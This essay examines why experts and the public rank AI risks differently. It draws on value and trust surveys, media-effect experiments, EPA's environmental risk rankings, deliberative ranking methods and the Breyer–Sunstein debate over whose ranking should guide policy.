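If values explain the gap, experts and the public should disagree about what matters in an AI system even when they agree about the facts. *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues, 2022) surveyed three groups about the same 12 values: a sample of Americans matched to the US census, AI practitioners, and crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online such as labelling data. The final sample, which excludes inattentive respondents, has 516 members of the public, 140 practitioners and 607 crowdworkers.

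Respondents picked the five values they thought most important for AI. Among the public, 76% picked safety, and more than 60% picked each of performance, privacy and accountability. The crowdworkers mostly agreed with the public, but practitioners picked safety and performance less often, and fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity more often.

Respondents also rated the importance of seven values in particular uses of AI, such as screening loan applicants or recommending films. After the researchers adjusted for demographics, politics and experience, practitioners' ratings were lower than the public's for six of the seven. The average difference across all seven was about 6 points out of 100, if the researchers' scale runs from 0 to 1, as seems likely from their figures.

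Fairness was one of the six, even though practitioners were more likely to put it in their top five. Both can be true because someone can put a value in their top five without rating it highly, as long as they rate most of the others lower. So the groups differed both in how highly they rated values and in how they ranked them, as in several of the risk surveys.

The difference in how experts and the public rank values resembles the one in Pew's survey, where experts ranked bias higher among their concerns than the public did. Someone who considers fairness one of the most important qualities of an AI system will probably rank biased decisions high among its dangers.

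Jakesch and colleagues estimate that political leaning accounts for about 27% of the difference over fairness. About 52% of the practitioners leaned liberal, compared with 26% of the public, and liberals were more likely to choose fairness. They also found that women and black respondents tended to rate the values as more important, and that the shortage of both groups among practitioners accounts for about 15% of the practitioners' lower ratings overall.

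The sample may exaggerate the political difference. Of the 175 practitioners who originally took part, 156 answered an open call on Twitter, and people who volunteer for a survey on responsible AI may care more about fairness than their colleagues do. The survey also couldn't show why people chose as they did, so *From Values to Frameworks* (2026) followed up by interviewing practitioners.

The practitioners' lower ratings of safety may do little to explain why they worry less about AI, because calling safety less important is close to being less worried about unsafe AI. Values unrelated to AI are a better test. O’Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2022), in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, measured several of these among 3,524 US adults and 425 master's students who had just finished a course on AI. Most of the students worked in technical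 jobs, but only about 12% worked directly in AI.

The students were about half a standard deviation less sceptical of technology than the public, and somewhat less averse to risk. They were also less individualistic and more egalitarian, which fits the experts' greater concern about bias. The researchers had too few students to include in their main statistical model, so it shows how values relate to views of AI only among the public.

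A rough calculation shows how much scepticism of technology might explain. In the German study, the academics' average risk ratings were about half a standard deviation below the public's. Suppose that people who are one standard deviation more sceptical of technology give risk ratings that are 0.4 standard deviations higher. The experts' lower scepticism would then produce a gap of

0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 standard deviations,

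or about two-fifths of the total. The 0.4 is only an assumption. Even if it is right, one of the four statements that measured scepticism was "I am worried about where all this technology is leading", which is nearly a question about AI risk.

### The nanotechnology comparison

Researchers had already compared how experts and laypeople see the risks of nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of molecules. For *Laypeople's and Experts' Perception of Nanotechnology Hazards*, Siegrist, Keller and colleagues (2007) asked 375 laypeople and 46 experts about 20 uses of nanotechnology and three other hazards, including asbestos. Both groups thought asbestos was much riskier than the uses of nanotechnology, but laypeople generally saw more risk than experts did.

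Knowledge probably isn't the whole explanation. In *Low Risks, High Public Concern?* (Scholz and Siegrist, 2008), laypeople received information about possible risks and benefits before giving their ratings, although a short description would not have made them experts. Their ratings depended on how much they trusted the authorities, what benefits they expected and how they felt about technology in general. Confidence in government agencies was an important predictor of the experts' ratings. Siegrist told Nanowerk (2007) that the experts also trusted those agencies more than the public did.

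Siegrist and colleagues concluded that the public would worry less if it trusted government agencies more. But a correlation between trust and low concern doesn't show which one causes the other. Someone who already thinks nanoparticles are harmless has little reason to distrust the agency that allows them in sunscreen.

Experts did not always worry less. *Current research on public perceptions of nanotechnology* reviews surveys of American nanotechnology scientists, who may have been more concerned than the public about the technology's effects on health and the environment.

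### Distrust of the people in charge

The public may worry more about AI because it distrusts the people who build and regulate it. Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) found signs of unusual distrust in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*. They asked random samples of US adults to rate AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general on 13 items, using a scale from 1 to 5 on which higher scores are more favourable.

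| Item | AI scientists, 2025 | Climate scientists, 2023 | Scientists in general, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.83 | 3.91 |
| Benefit people like me | 3.34 | 3.29 | 3.88 |
| Correct their mistakes | 3.22 | 3.22 | 3.37 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.62 | 3.56 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.31 | 3.19 |
| Avoid unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.99 | 2.85 |

AI scientists got their lowest score for unintended consequences, which Walter and colleagues see as the main source of the public's negative view of them. But the gap between them and scientists in general was slightly larger for trustworthiness. Americans gave AI scientists a fairly high score for competence, and thought AI science benefited them personally about as much as climate science did. They seem to doubt whether AI scientists are careful and well-intentioned more than whether they are skilled.

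The scores hardly changed between 2024 and 2025, and politics made little difference. In 2025, liberals scored AI scientists only 0.28 points higher than conservatives did, compared with a gap of 1.32 points for climate scientists.

Distrust probably doesn't raise the perceived risk of everything equally. A person who distrusts AI companies has good reason to doubt that they will protect personal data or test a product properly. That distrust gives less reason to expect criminals to misuse AI, because criminals would try even if every company were honest. The German study fits this idea. The public saw no more risk than academics did in criminal misuse, but far more in AI that explains its decisions, flies aeroplanes or drives cars, all of which are safe only if the developers have done their work well.

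General dislike of AI could also produce this pattern, because the academics already rated criminal misuse high, leaving the public little room to rate it higher. A better test would be to ask people whom they trust and how they rate each risk, then check whether trust predicts some ratings better than others.

Support for AI regulation also varies with whom people trust. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) found, in a 2023 survey of US adults, that people who trusted the government were more likely to support regulation, while people who trusted AI companies were less likely to. Someone who distrusts both may see serious risks and still doubt that a new law would help. LeoDex's *Anthropic Survey* reports that in Anthropic's survey of Americans, 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about the technology and 43% trusted independent experts.

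Distrust can explain a gap between experts and the public only if the public is more distrustful, and in Pew's survey the difference was small. The share with little or no confidence was 4 points higher among the public for companies and 9 points higher for the government. Suppose that each kind of distrust makes a person 30 points more likely to be highly concerned about a typical risk. The differences in trust would then account for

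0.3 × (4 + 9) ≈ 4 points

of the 11-point average gap in concern. The true figure could be larger if distrust affects the public more than it affects experts, who can partly check a company's statements for themselves.

### What experts stand to gain

Many experts earn their living from AI and may profit further if it spreads. According to Pew Research Center figures reported in EMARKETER's *Experts miscalculate consumers’ AI trust and use*, 76% of AI experts thought that AI would benefit them personally, compared with 24% of US adults. People who expect to gain from a technology may play down its dangers, particularly those they could be causing themselves. They can do this without being dishonest, since most people find it easier to believe that their work is useful than that it is harmful.

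Other industries show a similar pattern. *Perceptions of risk from nanotechnologies and trust in stakeholders* reports an Australian survey in which 66% of the public thought nanotechnology posed a risk to health, compared with 27% of academics, 21% of government respondents and 5% of business respondents. The government and business groups had only about 20 people each, so the 5% represents one person. The difference between the public and the academics is much more reliable.

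Scholz and Siegrist describe similar research in which senior managers in the chemical industry were less concerned about chemicals than the public was. They suggest that the managers may have counted the benefits of chemicals when they judged the risks. Toxicologists also saw less risk than laypeople did, so financial interest probably isn't the only reason for the managers' lower concern.

The evidence on whether personal stakes shape experts' views of AI is mixed. Among the experts Pew surveyed, those at companies had more confidence in AI companies than those at universities did, as we would expect from a conflict of interest. But Pew's experts were slightly more concerned than the public about inaccurate information and equally concerned about biased decisions. AI systems produce both directly, so we would expect experts to rate these risks low if they were playing down the harms of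 their own work.

Experts also don't oppose government regulation much more than the public does. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found almost identical support for it among the students and the public, although the students were much more likely to expect personal benefits and much more supportive of using AI. Members of the public who expected benefits from AI were more supportive of using it, but not less supportive of governing it.

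Self-interest more plausibly explains the gap on jobs. The students overwhelmingly supported using AI to automate labour, while the public was divided. Both groups were wary of autonomous weapons, predictive policing and systems that recommend news or products. Automation is the only use on the researchers' list that threatens other people's incomes while raising demand for the students' skills.

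Pew's figures show how strong the effect would have to be to explain the whole gap. Let *b* be the percentage of people who are highly concerned about job loss among those who expect to benefit from AI, and *n* the percentage among everyone else. If these percentages are the same for experts and the public, then

experts: 0.76*b* + 0.24*n* = 25

public: 0.24*b* + 0.76*n* = 56

Expecting to benefit from AI could explain the whole 31-point gap between experts and the public only if about 11% of people who expect to benefit, and about 70% of those who don't, were highly concerned about job loss. That difference of about 60 points is implausibly large. A 20-point difference would explain about 10 of the 31 points. Even that assumes that expecting to benefit reduces worry, but people who aren't worried about their jobs may be more likely to expect benefits.

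### Workers' beliefs about losing their jobs

Most workers who lose their jobs to AI won't have chosen that risk. A translator can refuse to use AI, but can't stop clients from replacing translators with it. People in the hazard studies of the 1970s also saw nuclear power as a risk others had imposed on them.

If personal stakes drive concern, workers whose jobs are more exposed to AI should be more worried. In *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) asked US workers how likely they were to lose their job to generative AI within two years. The average answer was 20%, with 21% among workers in more exposed occupations and 16% among those in less exposed ones.

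Workers who used AI in their jobs gave an average of 25%, compared with 18% for those who didn't. Fear also rose with use, even among people with similar occupations and backgrounds. An extra ten hours of use a week was associated with an increase of 3.2 points. Frightened workers were more likely to use AI for central parts of their job, such as programming, and less frightened workers to use it for writing. Hartley and colleagues think workers learn what AI can replace by using it.

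Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) found the same pattern among users of its Claude models. Users in roles more exposed to AI were more concerned about displacement, as were those whose work AI had sped up the most. The people who gain most from AI at work may also fear it most. For example, a programmer who finishes a week's work in a day benefits from the speed, but the employer may then decide it needs fewer programmers.

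The 20% average is high. In a 2024 survey by the New York Federal Reserve, workers put their chance of losing their job for any reason at 13% over the next year. If that risk stayed the same for two years, it would add up to

1 − 0.87² ≈ 24%.

AI alone would then account for about four-fifths of the total risk that workers perceive. But workers' answers were deeply divided. Among those who didn't use AI in their jobs, 53% put the risk below 5%. For the overall average to reach 18%, the other 47% must have given an average of about 33% or more. Asking for a percentage may also have inflated the lowest answers, as it can with estimates of extinction.

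Hartley and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of AI on layoffs or job openings in exposed occupations, and could rule out mass displacement so far. They conclude that the evidence doesn't support the workers' fears. That is true of the labour market to date, but the fears are about the two years after the workers were asked. The researchers first asked in 2025, so none of those two-year periods has ended.

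Personal stakes explain only part of the public's concern about jobs. The average answers of workers more and less exposed to AI differed by only 5 points, and the German ratings suggested that many people were worried about other people's jobs.

### Experts as a source of public fear

If the media explain the gap, the public's ranking should follow the dangers that get the most coverage, while experts, who have other sources of information, should be less affected. Experts may also cause some of that coverage. In *The role of experts in the public perception of risk*, Neri and Cozman (2020) analysed Twitter posts about AI from 2007 to 2018. They found that users mostly associated the risk of AI with existential threats, which became a popular subject at the end of 2014 because of public statements by experts rather than a disaster.

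The physicist Stephen Hawking warned in December 2014 that AI could end the human race. Hawking didn't work on AI, so the experts who frighten the public may not be the kind who appear in expert surveys. The machine learning authors whom Gruetzemacher's team surveyed thought existential risks less likely than other risks. A reader who heard mainly from the most worried scientists could easily think their view was typical.

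News coverage of AI has also become more negative and has focused more on harmful consequences, according to research that Walter and colleagues cite. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, cite a study of British headlines in which alarming stories often had existential themes. Some experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that talk of superintelligence and extinction may distract the public from more pressing problems.

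### Testing whether extinction crowds out other fears

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, mostly Americans. Participants read five headlines with short introductions, either about AI causing a catastrophe, about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the three sets would differ in subject but not tone.

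Reading about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a scale from 1 to 5 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They also rated AI as more capable of causing present harms, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, although the 0.12-point increase was not significant after the researchers corrected for the large number of tests.

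In the second experiment, however, people who read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a scale from 1 to 10, which just missed statistical significance after the correction. The third experiment, with 4,800 people, found a rise of 0.11 points, and its margin of error makes a fall of more than about 0.2 unlikely. The two estimates differ by more than sampling error would normally produce. This may be because people in the second experiment rated only one randomly chosen present harm, while those in the third rated them all.

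Participants thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones, regardless of what they had read. They rated the impact of the two about equally, perhaps because the impact scale had a fixed maximum, like the sliders in the 18-risk survey.

Hoes and Gilardi tested only five headlines, far fewer than people see over years of news, and measured opinions only in the short term. Distraction could also affect regulators. Even if voters can worry about bias and extinction at the same time, a regulator with ten staff may have to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point, noting that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

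*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) also finds little support for the claim that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. Attention to present harms has not fallen as that talk has grown, and has sometimes risen with it. But both could have grown because interest in AI grew, and attention to present harms might have grown faster without the talk of existential risk.

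### Why coverage can leave the ranking unchanged

News coverage can make a risk more salient (easier to bring to mind) without moving it up a ranking. Suppose people rate misinformation 3.8 out of 5, job loss 3.6 and extinction 2.5. After a month of stories about extinction, its rating rises by 0.3 and the other two rise by 0.1, roughly the effects Hoes and Gilardi found. The gap between extinction and job loss shrinks from 1.1 points to 0.9, but the order stays the same.

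If a pollster asked people to name their greatest fear about AI, far more of them might say extinction, because stories about it would be fresh in their minds and they wouldn't have a list of other risks to consider.

Stories about one danger may also make people more worried about AI in general, as the rise in concern about present harms suggests. That would widen the level gap if experts were less affected, but it would have little effect on the rank gap. The order of the risks could change if the effects of many stories added up, or if two risks were already nearly tied.

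Coverage of familiar dangers may motivate people more than coverage of extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction have not led to sustained public action, and that concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people. They write as campaigners and policy advocates who want the public to act, so they study what motivates people, which may not be what people consider most dangerous.

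Differences in media use explain little of the variation in how Americans view AI scientists. In the 2025 survey by Walter and colleagues, political ideology alone explained about 2% of that variation, and ideology and media use together explained about 7%. For climate scientists, the figures were 31% and 49%. But if nearly all news outlets cover AI in the same way, comparing their audiences will miss any effect the coverage has on all of them.

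In the experiments, the headlines about catastrophe raised ratings of AI's capability to cause one by 6% to 7% of the scale's length. In the German study, the public and academics differed by about 21% of the scale in their ratings of how likely humans are to lose control of AI. If the two measures are comparable, one set of headlines could produce roughly a third of that gap, but only if the effect lasted and the headlines did not affect the academics.

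## What happened when agencies and panels tried to reconcile the two rankings

A government agency has one budget, so if experts and the public disagree about which risks are worst, it has to follow one ranking or find some way to combine them. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) faced this problem with pollution long before anyone surveyed the public about AI.

### Thirty-one environmental problems

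In 1986 EPA's head, Lee Thomas, asked some 75 of the agency's senior managers and specialists to compare 31 environmental problems, from radon gas in homes to global warming. They published their results in February 1987 as *Unfinished Business*. Frederick Allen, a member of the task force, compared its rankings with public opinion in EPA Journal's *Environmental Risk* (1987).

The task force considered cancer, other health effects, ecological damage, and "welfare" effects such as damage to materials. It counted only the risk that remained under existing controls, and used its collective judgment where it lacked data. It ranked the problems separately for each kind of harm and did not combine these rankings into a single order of all 31. Radon ranked high for health and low for ecological damage, and the reverse was true of global warming, so which is the greater risk depends on how much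 weight health gets.

For the public's ranking, the agency used polls on 15 problems that the Roper Organization had conducted from 1984 to 1986.

| Problem | Public's rank, of 15 | EPA task force's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical waste disposal | 1st | Medium to low |
| Water pollution | 2nd | High for ecology, low for health |
| Chemical plant accidents | 3rd | Mixed, or medium to low |
| Outdoor air pollution | 4th | High to medium |
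| Oil tanker spills | 5th | Mixed, or medium to low |
| Exposure to pollutants at work | 6th | High for health |
| Pesticides in food | 7th | High to medium |
| Contaminated drinking water | 9th | High for health |
| Indoor air pollution | 10th | High for health |
| Chemicals in consumer products | 11th | High for health |
| Global warming | 15th | High for ecology, low for health |

The public and the task force agreed about outdoor air. They disagreed most about hazardous waste and chemical accidents, which worried the public more, and about indoor air, consumer products and global warming, which worried the task force more.

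This is a looser comparison than the paired AI surveys, because the two groups had different lists and answered different questions. Allen suggests that experts usually think about society as a whole while the public thinks about personal risk, but the polls he cites don't fit that explanation well. Seventy-six per cent of people called chemical waste disposal one of the most serious environmental problems, but only 16% thought toxic waste was close enough to their homes to threaten their health. At least 60% must therefore have been worried about other people's health, or about something other than health.

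A better explanation may be that the task force ranked problems by their total effect on the country. Suppose 2,000 people live near a waste dump that gives each of them a 1 in 100 chance of cancer, and 100 million people use a household product that gives each of them a 1 in 100,000 chance. The dump causes 20 cancers and the product causes 1,000. The product ranks far higher by total harm, although each person near the dump faces 1,000 times the risk of someone using the product. The task force recognised that hazardous waste was a very serious risk in some places, but ranked it lower because few people lived near enough to be affected.

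### Whose order the money followed

EPA's priorities were closer to the public's ranking than to the task force's. *EPA Staff Ranks Environmental Problems According to Danger* (Rachel's Hazardous Waste News, 1987) reports that the agency put major effort into hazardous waste sites and leaking underground tanks, which the task force considered relatively low risks. The agency gave little attention to indoor radon, consumer products or global warming.

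Congress, rather than EPA's managers, had led the agency to follow the public's order. As EPA's *Reducing Risk* (1990) describes, people took their worries to Congress, which passed a law about each one, and the agency spent the money Congress provided.

The mismatch doesn't prove that EPA was wasting money. The task force pointed out that some risks may have been low because the agency was working on them. A ranking of remaining risks also doesn't show where extra money would do the most good. Suppose one problem kills 1,000 people a year and another kills 200. If $10 million could cut deaths from the larger problem by 1% or from the smaller one by 20%, it would save 10 lives a year if spent on the larger problem and 40 if spent on the smaller one. Alvin Alm, a former deputy head of EPA, argued in EPA Journal (1991) that managers must ultimately rank problems by how much they can reduce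 each risk.

### A second panel of experts

William Reilly, who became head of EPA in 1989, asked the agency's Science Advisory Board to review the 1987 rankings. The board, made up of outside scientists and engineers, formed a 39-person committee that held 12 public meetings and reported in September 1990.

The EPA Science Advisory Board found serious faults in the list of 31 problems. Because the list followed the agency's laws and programmes, it compared pollutants with sources of pollution, such as oil spills, and with groups of people, such as workers. The same solvent could count towards worker exposure, indoor air pollution and consumer products. The list also left out the decline in genetic diversity, a problem the board considered very serious. The board's health specialists doubted that anyone could rank health risks accurately with the data available.

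The board therefore didn't try to produce a complete ranking. It sorted ecological problems into three groups, with habitat destruction, species loss, ozone depletion and climate change in the highest and oil spills and groundwater pollution in the lowest. For health, it named four relatively high risks: outdoor air pollution, workers' exposure to chemicals, indoor pollution and contaminated drinking water.

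*Reducing Risk* made ten recommendations, mainly that EPA should concentrate on the best opportunities to reduce risk and reflect this in its plans and budget. It also recommended that the agency take ecological risks as seriously as health risks, prevent pollution rather than clean it up, and collect better data.

The board wrote that public perceptions of risk include values such as justice and equity, which government has a duty to protect, and that EPA should balance those perceptions with the science. It also wanted scientists to understand the public's concerns better. But only one of its ten recommendations dealt with public opinion, and it was to improve the public's understanding of risk. None explained how to strike the balance.

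By then, the public's view of some risks seemed to have moved closer to the experts'. *Comparing perceptions of risk*, a textbook summary, compares the board's priorities with a US poll from March 1990. In that poll, 60% called damage to the ozone layer very serious, and 48% said the same of climate change, which had come last in the earlier polls. Allen predicted in 1987 that people would probably rank global warming much higher if they knew more about it.

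Only 22% of respondents called indoor air pollution very serious, and 17% said the same of radon, compared with 66% for hazardous waste sites. EPA was already trying to inform people about radon in 1987. Those efforts had not made radon a leading concern, though information may have changed the public's ranking of global warming.

### What critics said, and what changed

In a 1991 forum in EPA Journal, Lawrie Mott of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, objected that ranking would turn into triage, with a few problems at the top getting money while the rest languished. Mott wanted the government to find more money instead of making programmes compete for it, and argued that a scientific comparison couldn't reflect the special importance of children or people's stronger objection to risks they hadn't chosen.

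Bernard Goldstein, who chaired a National Academy of Sciences committee on risk assessment, supported using science to compare existing hazards, but he worried that a budget based on measurable risks would neglect hazards that did not yet exist. Screening a new chemical before it goes on sale may prevent a great deal of harm, but nobody can count the cancers it prevented. A ranking of AI risks based on harm so far would have the same problem, because it would rank fraud and false information above loss of control, whatever the true danger of each.

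Supporters thought ranking was unavoidable because money was limited. Senator Steve Symms compared it to paying off the loans with the highest interest rates first. Nicholas Reding, an executive at the chemical company Monsanto, agreed that science should guide priorities but warned against leaving the public out. Influenced by public concern, Monsanto had promised to cut its toxic air emissions by 90% by the end of 1992, although its own data indicated that the emissions posed no health risk.

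The rankings influenced EPA less than their creators hoped. Alm wrote that *Unfinished Business* won praise from senior staff but had little effect on the agency's priorities. Reilly said in 1991 that risk was already guiding budget decisions. But Senator Joseph Lieberman complained the same year that EPA had requested only $4 million for its 1992 strategy against lead poisoning, which he considered the most significant environmental risk to American children.

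Even a determined head of EPA had limited freedom to move money. About 100 congressional committees and subcommittees had some say over environmental policy, and the agency faced hundreds of deadlines set by law. An agency could adopt the experts' ranking in a report, but it needed the agreement of politicians who answered to the public before it could budget accordingly. Comparative ranking was never widely used across the federal government.

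### The Carnegie Mellon method

The EPA had compared an expert ranking based on months of work with the answers people gave to pollsters. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed a procedure for a fairer comparison, in which both groups get the same information and time to think.

*A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)* (Florig, Morgan and colleagues, 2001) reports that earlier ranking exercises had described risks in widely varying terms. The materials used in those exercises made it hard to compare the risks on every important quality, and nobody had checked whether the results were valid or whether another group would reproduce them.

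In the Carnegie Mellon method, the organisers define the risks and describe each one using the same set of attributes, such as how many people it is likely to kill. Participants study the descriptions and rank the risks alone. They then discuss the risks in a small group and agree on a group ranking, which doesn't have to match everyone's private view. Finally, each person ranks the risks again. Comparing a person's first and last rankings shows whether the discussion changed their mind.

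The researchers tested the method with 218 professional risk managers, who ranked health and safety risks to pupils at a fictitious middle school. In the "holistic" procedure, the managers put the risks in order directly. In the "multiattribute" procedure, they judged how much each attribute mattered, and those judgments determined the order. The two procedures gave reasonably consistent results for both individuals and groups, and the managers were highly satisfied with how their groups had reached decisions.

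Individuals and groups ranked the risks similarly, even though people didn't always agree on how important each attribute was. The invented scores below show how this can happen. One person gives 60% of the weight to deaths and 20% to each of the other two attributes, while the other person gives 60% to lack of control.

| Risk | Deaths | Injuries and illness | Lack of control | Score if deaths matter most | Score if control matters most |
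|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus crashes | 8 | 7 | 8 | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| Food poisoning | 3 | 5 | 6 | 4.0 | 5.2 |
| Sports injuries | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2.2 | 1.8 |

Both people rank the risks in the same order because bus crashes score highest on every attribute and sports injuries score lowest. Their different values would lead them to opposite orders if they compared a risk that scores 9, 5 and 1 on the three attributes with one that scores 1, 5 and 9. The first person would give these risks 6.6 and 3.4, and the second would give them 3.4 and 6.6.

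Agreement in a test therefore depends partly on which risks the organisers choose. Many AI risks resemble the harder pair. False information, for example, is common and usually does limited harm, while human extinction may be very unlikely but would be the worst possible outcome. Two people who accepted the same facts about both could still rank them differently, even after a long discussion.

The method can also help explain why experts and the public disagree. As in the hazard studies of the 1970s, the two groups may see the same attributes in a risk but weigh them differently, which a single risk score can't show. If engineers and parents read the same descriptions and still rank the risks differently, researchers can compare the weights each group gives to each attribute to see whether they disagree about values.

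The 218 managers were all professionals, so their results don't show how closely laypeople would agree with professionals. EPA, which funded some of the work, wanted evidence about the public too. According to EPA's *Grantee Research Project Results*, the researchers planned to measure how satisfied participants were, how consistent each person's rankings were, and how closely lay groups agreed with one another. Close agreement among lay groups would suggest that the method gives repeatable results, but those groups could all still differ from the managers.

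Deliberative ranking takes more effort than an ordinary poll, so it matters whether it produces a different ranking. Earlier evaluations compared only rankings from different stages of the deliberative procedure. *Examining the Effectiveness of Risk Elicitations* (2019) compared a deliberative ranking of homeland security risks with a nationally representative survey.

The US Department of Homeland Security has used an adapted version of the method for its own priorities. *Augmenting the Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks* describes how the department compared threats that cross the country's borders, including terrorism, drug smuggling, diseases and invasive species. The department looked for consensus on which threats stood out from the rest, a less ambitious goal than a complete ranking. Like the Science Advisory Board's broad groups, this approach avoids arguments over a risk's exact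 rank.

### A public ranking for OpenAI

In June 2023, the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked 1,000 Americans to rank priorities for making AI safe (*Participatory AI Risk Prioritization*, 2023). The sample matched the US population on age, sex, income and region. OpenAI had agreed to take part in the project and respond to it.

Participants saw two statements at a time about what they might want to ensure and had to choose the one they preferred, so they couldn't call everything important. They could also add their own statements. The final list had 136 statements, 92 from the organisers and 44 from participants. Each statement's score was based on how often it won.

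The statement with the highest score, 67, was that people should fully understand AI systems, and that relying too much on something they don't understand is a huge concern. A call for sufficient regulation came second with 66. Removing regulations and letting AI "run wild" came last with 20. The organisers also sorted the statements into 15 categories, which they ranked by average score.

| Category | Rank | What it covers |
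|---|---|---|
| Oversight | 1st | Human control and monitoring of AI |
| Understanding | 2nd | How well people understand AI systems |
| Governance | 3rd | Regulation, transparency and accountability |
| Misuse | 4th | Scams, surveillance, weapons, disinformation |
| Performance and truthfulness | 5th | Errors and unreliable answers |
| Advanced AI | 6th | AI "taking over" or developing survival instincts |
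| Social and economic | 9th | Jobs, inequality, democracy, the environment |
| Cognitive impact | 12th | Effects on critical thinking and creativity |
| Non-interference | 15th | Harm from heavy-handed regulation |

The Collective Intelligence Project concluded that people cared more about good governance than about any specific risk. That may be true, but general statements have an advantage in this kind of ranking. The wish that AI "is used to help (not hurt) people", which hardly anyone would oppose, came fourth. A mild call for regulation came second, while a demand to regulate AI like nuclear weapons had the third-lowest score, 35.

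The categories also make it hard to rank particular risks. Misuse came first and advanced AI third, ahead of social and economic harms. But the social and economic score is an average of 21 statements on subjects as different as jobs and the environment, so its low rank doesn't show that people were unconcerned about unemployment. The top statement also combines two subjects, understanding and overreliance, and people who voted for it may have cared about only one of them. Understanding ranked second among the categories, while cognitive impact, which covers one of the main dangers of overreliance, ranked 12th.

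Small differences between scores mean little. If each person voted 30 times and a score is the percentage of contests won, each statement appeared in about

1,000 × 30 × 2 / 136 ≈ 441

contests, giving a margin of error of nearly 5 points. The top five scores ranged only from 63 to 67.

Participants wrote all five of those statements. If authorship made no difference, the chance of that happening would be about 1 in 330. People may have preferred statements in ordinary language, or the newer statements may have received fewer votes, which makes extreme scores more likely. In either case, a list written only by the organisers would have produced a different top five. But the organisers removed statements they couldn't act on, such as one saying that humans shouldn't be dabbling in AI at all, so anyone who wanted to stop AI development had no direct way to vote for that.

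The project was closer to an opinion poll than to the Carnegie Mellon method because its 1,000 participants voted without discussing the statements as a group. Six of them later joined a roundtable with OpenAI, too late to change the ranking. The organisers chose these six from the first volunteers who seemed seriously interested, so the group didn't represent the other participants. One of the six said that AI could weaken independent thinking, as satellite navigation had weakened people's ability to remember routes, and that she saw herself "falling into that same trap".

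The organisers report no expert ranking of the 136 statements, so the results can't show whether experts would have ranked them differently. A comparison like Carnegie Mellon's would also need a description of each risk that both groups could accept. The Carnegie Mellon researchers could describe the dangers of a fictitious school in exact numbers, but experts and the public disagree about how likely loss of control is, so descriptions of that risk would have to present a range of estimates.

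In its response, OpenAI agreed that overreliance needed more thorough evaluation and pointed to work it had already done on it. It said it was committed to research and partnerships in line with the project's recommendations, which included testing for overreliance, monitoring the effects of AI systems after release and sharing data on how people use them. It did not name any decision it would change because of the ranking.

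## Whose ranking should guide policy

An agency that reads these surveys has to decide how much each ranking should count. Lawyers, psychologists and philosophers were arguing about this long before AI became a political issue, mostly over toxic waste, pesticides and nuclear power. In *The Laws of Fear*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2001) distinguishes technocrats, who want regulators to follow the evidence and educate people who have the facts wrong, from populists, who want government to respond to what citizens fear. Few people in the debate hold either view in its pure form.

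### The case for letting experts lead

Stephen Breyer, who later joined the US Supreme Court, argued in *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993) that public alarm sends money to the wrong dangers. Zubler (1994) describes some of his examples in a review of the book. The cleanup of a toxic waste site in New Hampshire cost an extra $9.3 million so that children could safely eat the dirt there on 245 days a year instead of 70, although the site was a swamp where no children ate dirt. A federal rule on fires in aircraft cabins cost about $100,000 for each life saved, while a rule on hazardous waste disposal cost $4.2 billion for each life saved.

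At the cabin rule's cost per life saved, $4.2 billion would save 42,000 lives. Cabin fires kill far fewer people than that, so spending it all that way couldn't save that many, but moving even a small part of the money to cheaper protections would probably save more lives.

Breyer blamed a vicious circle in which a frightened public presses Congress to act, and Congress passes strict but inconsistent laws. Regulators then have to fill gaps in the science with assumptions that look arbitrary, which makes the public more suspicious and increases the pressure on Congress. Breyer wanted a small group of civil servants, trained in several agencies and protected from politics, to set priorities across the whole government. He hoped their results would gradually earn the public's trust.

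Sunstein supports this proposal with evidence from psychology. People tend to judge how likely a danger is by how easily they can think of an example, which is called the availability heuristic. Sales of earthquake insurance rise sharply after an earthquake and fall as memories fade, although the danger has not changed to match. A regulator who followed public concern would shift spending in the same way.

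People may also notice a technology's risks and overlook its benefits. Parents in New York demanded that schools remove asbestos, although experts thought the risk was small. When the work closed schools for weeks, many parents changed their minds. The British comparison fits this explanation, since AI researchers and the public selected the same main harms but the public selected far fewer benefits.

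At Breyer's confirmation hearing in 1994, Senator Joseph Biden called this way of thinking "presumptuous and elitist". Biden argued that Americans know coal dust kills more people than nuclear power does but still fear reactors more, and that more statistics would not change this preference. Breyer had anticipated the charge in his book, arguing that a single group with published criteria would replace many scattered decisions with a few clear ones, which Congress and the public could more easily understand and control.

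That answer deals with accountability better than with trust. In the survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, majorities of both voters and machine learning authors wanted international bodies and non-governmental organisations to manage AI's risks, and voters were more wary of national governments than the machine learning authors were. A national panel of risk specialists would therefore start with little goodwill. Sunstein accepts that regulation needs public confidence to work, even when the public's distrust isn't fully rational.

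### What expert rankings leave out

Paul Slovic, one of the psychologists behind the hazard studies of the 1970s, thinks ordinary people have a "rival rationality" that deserves respect, because they judge risks by deaths and also by qualities such as consent, fairness and the threat to future generations.

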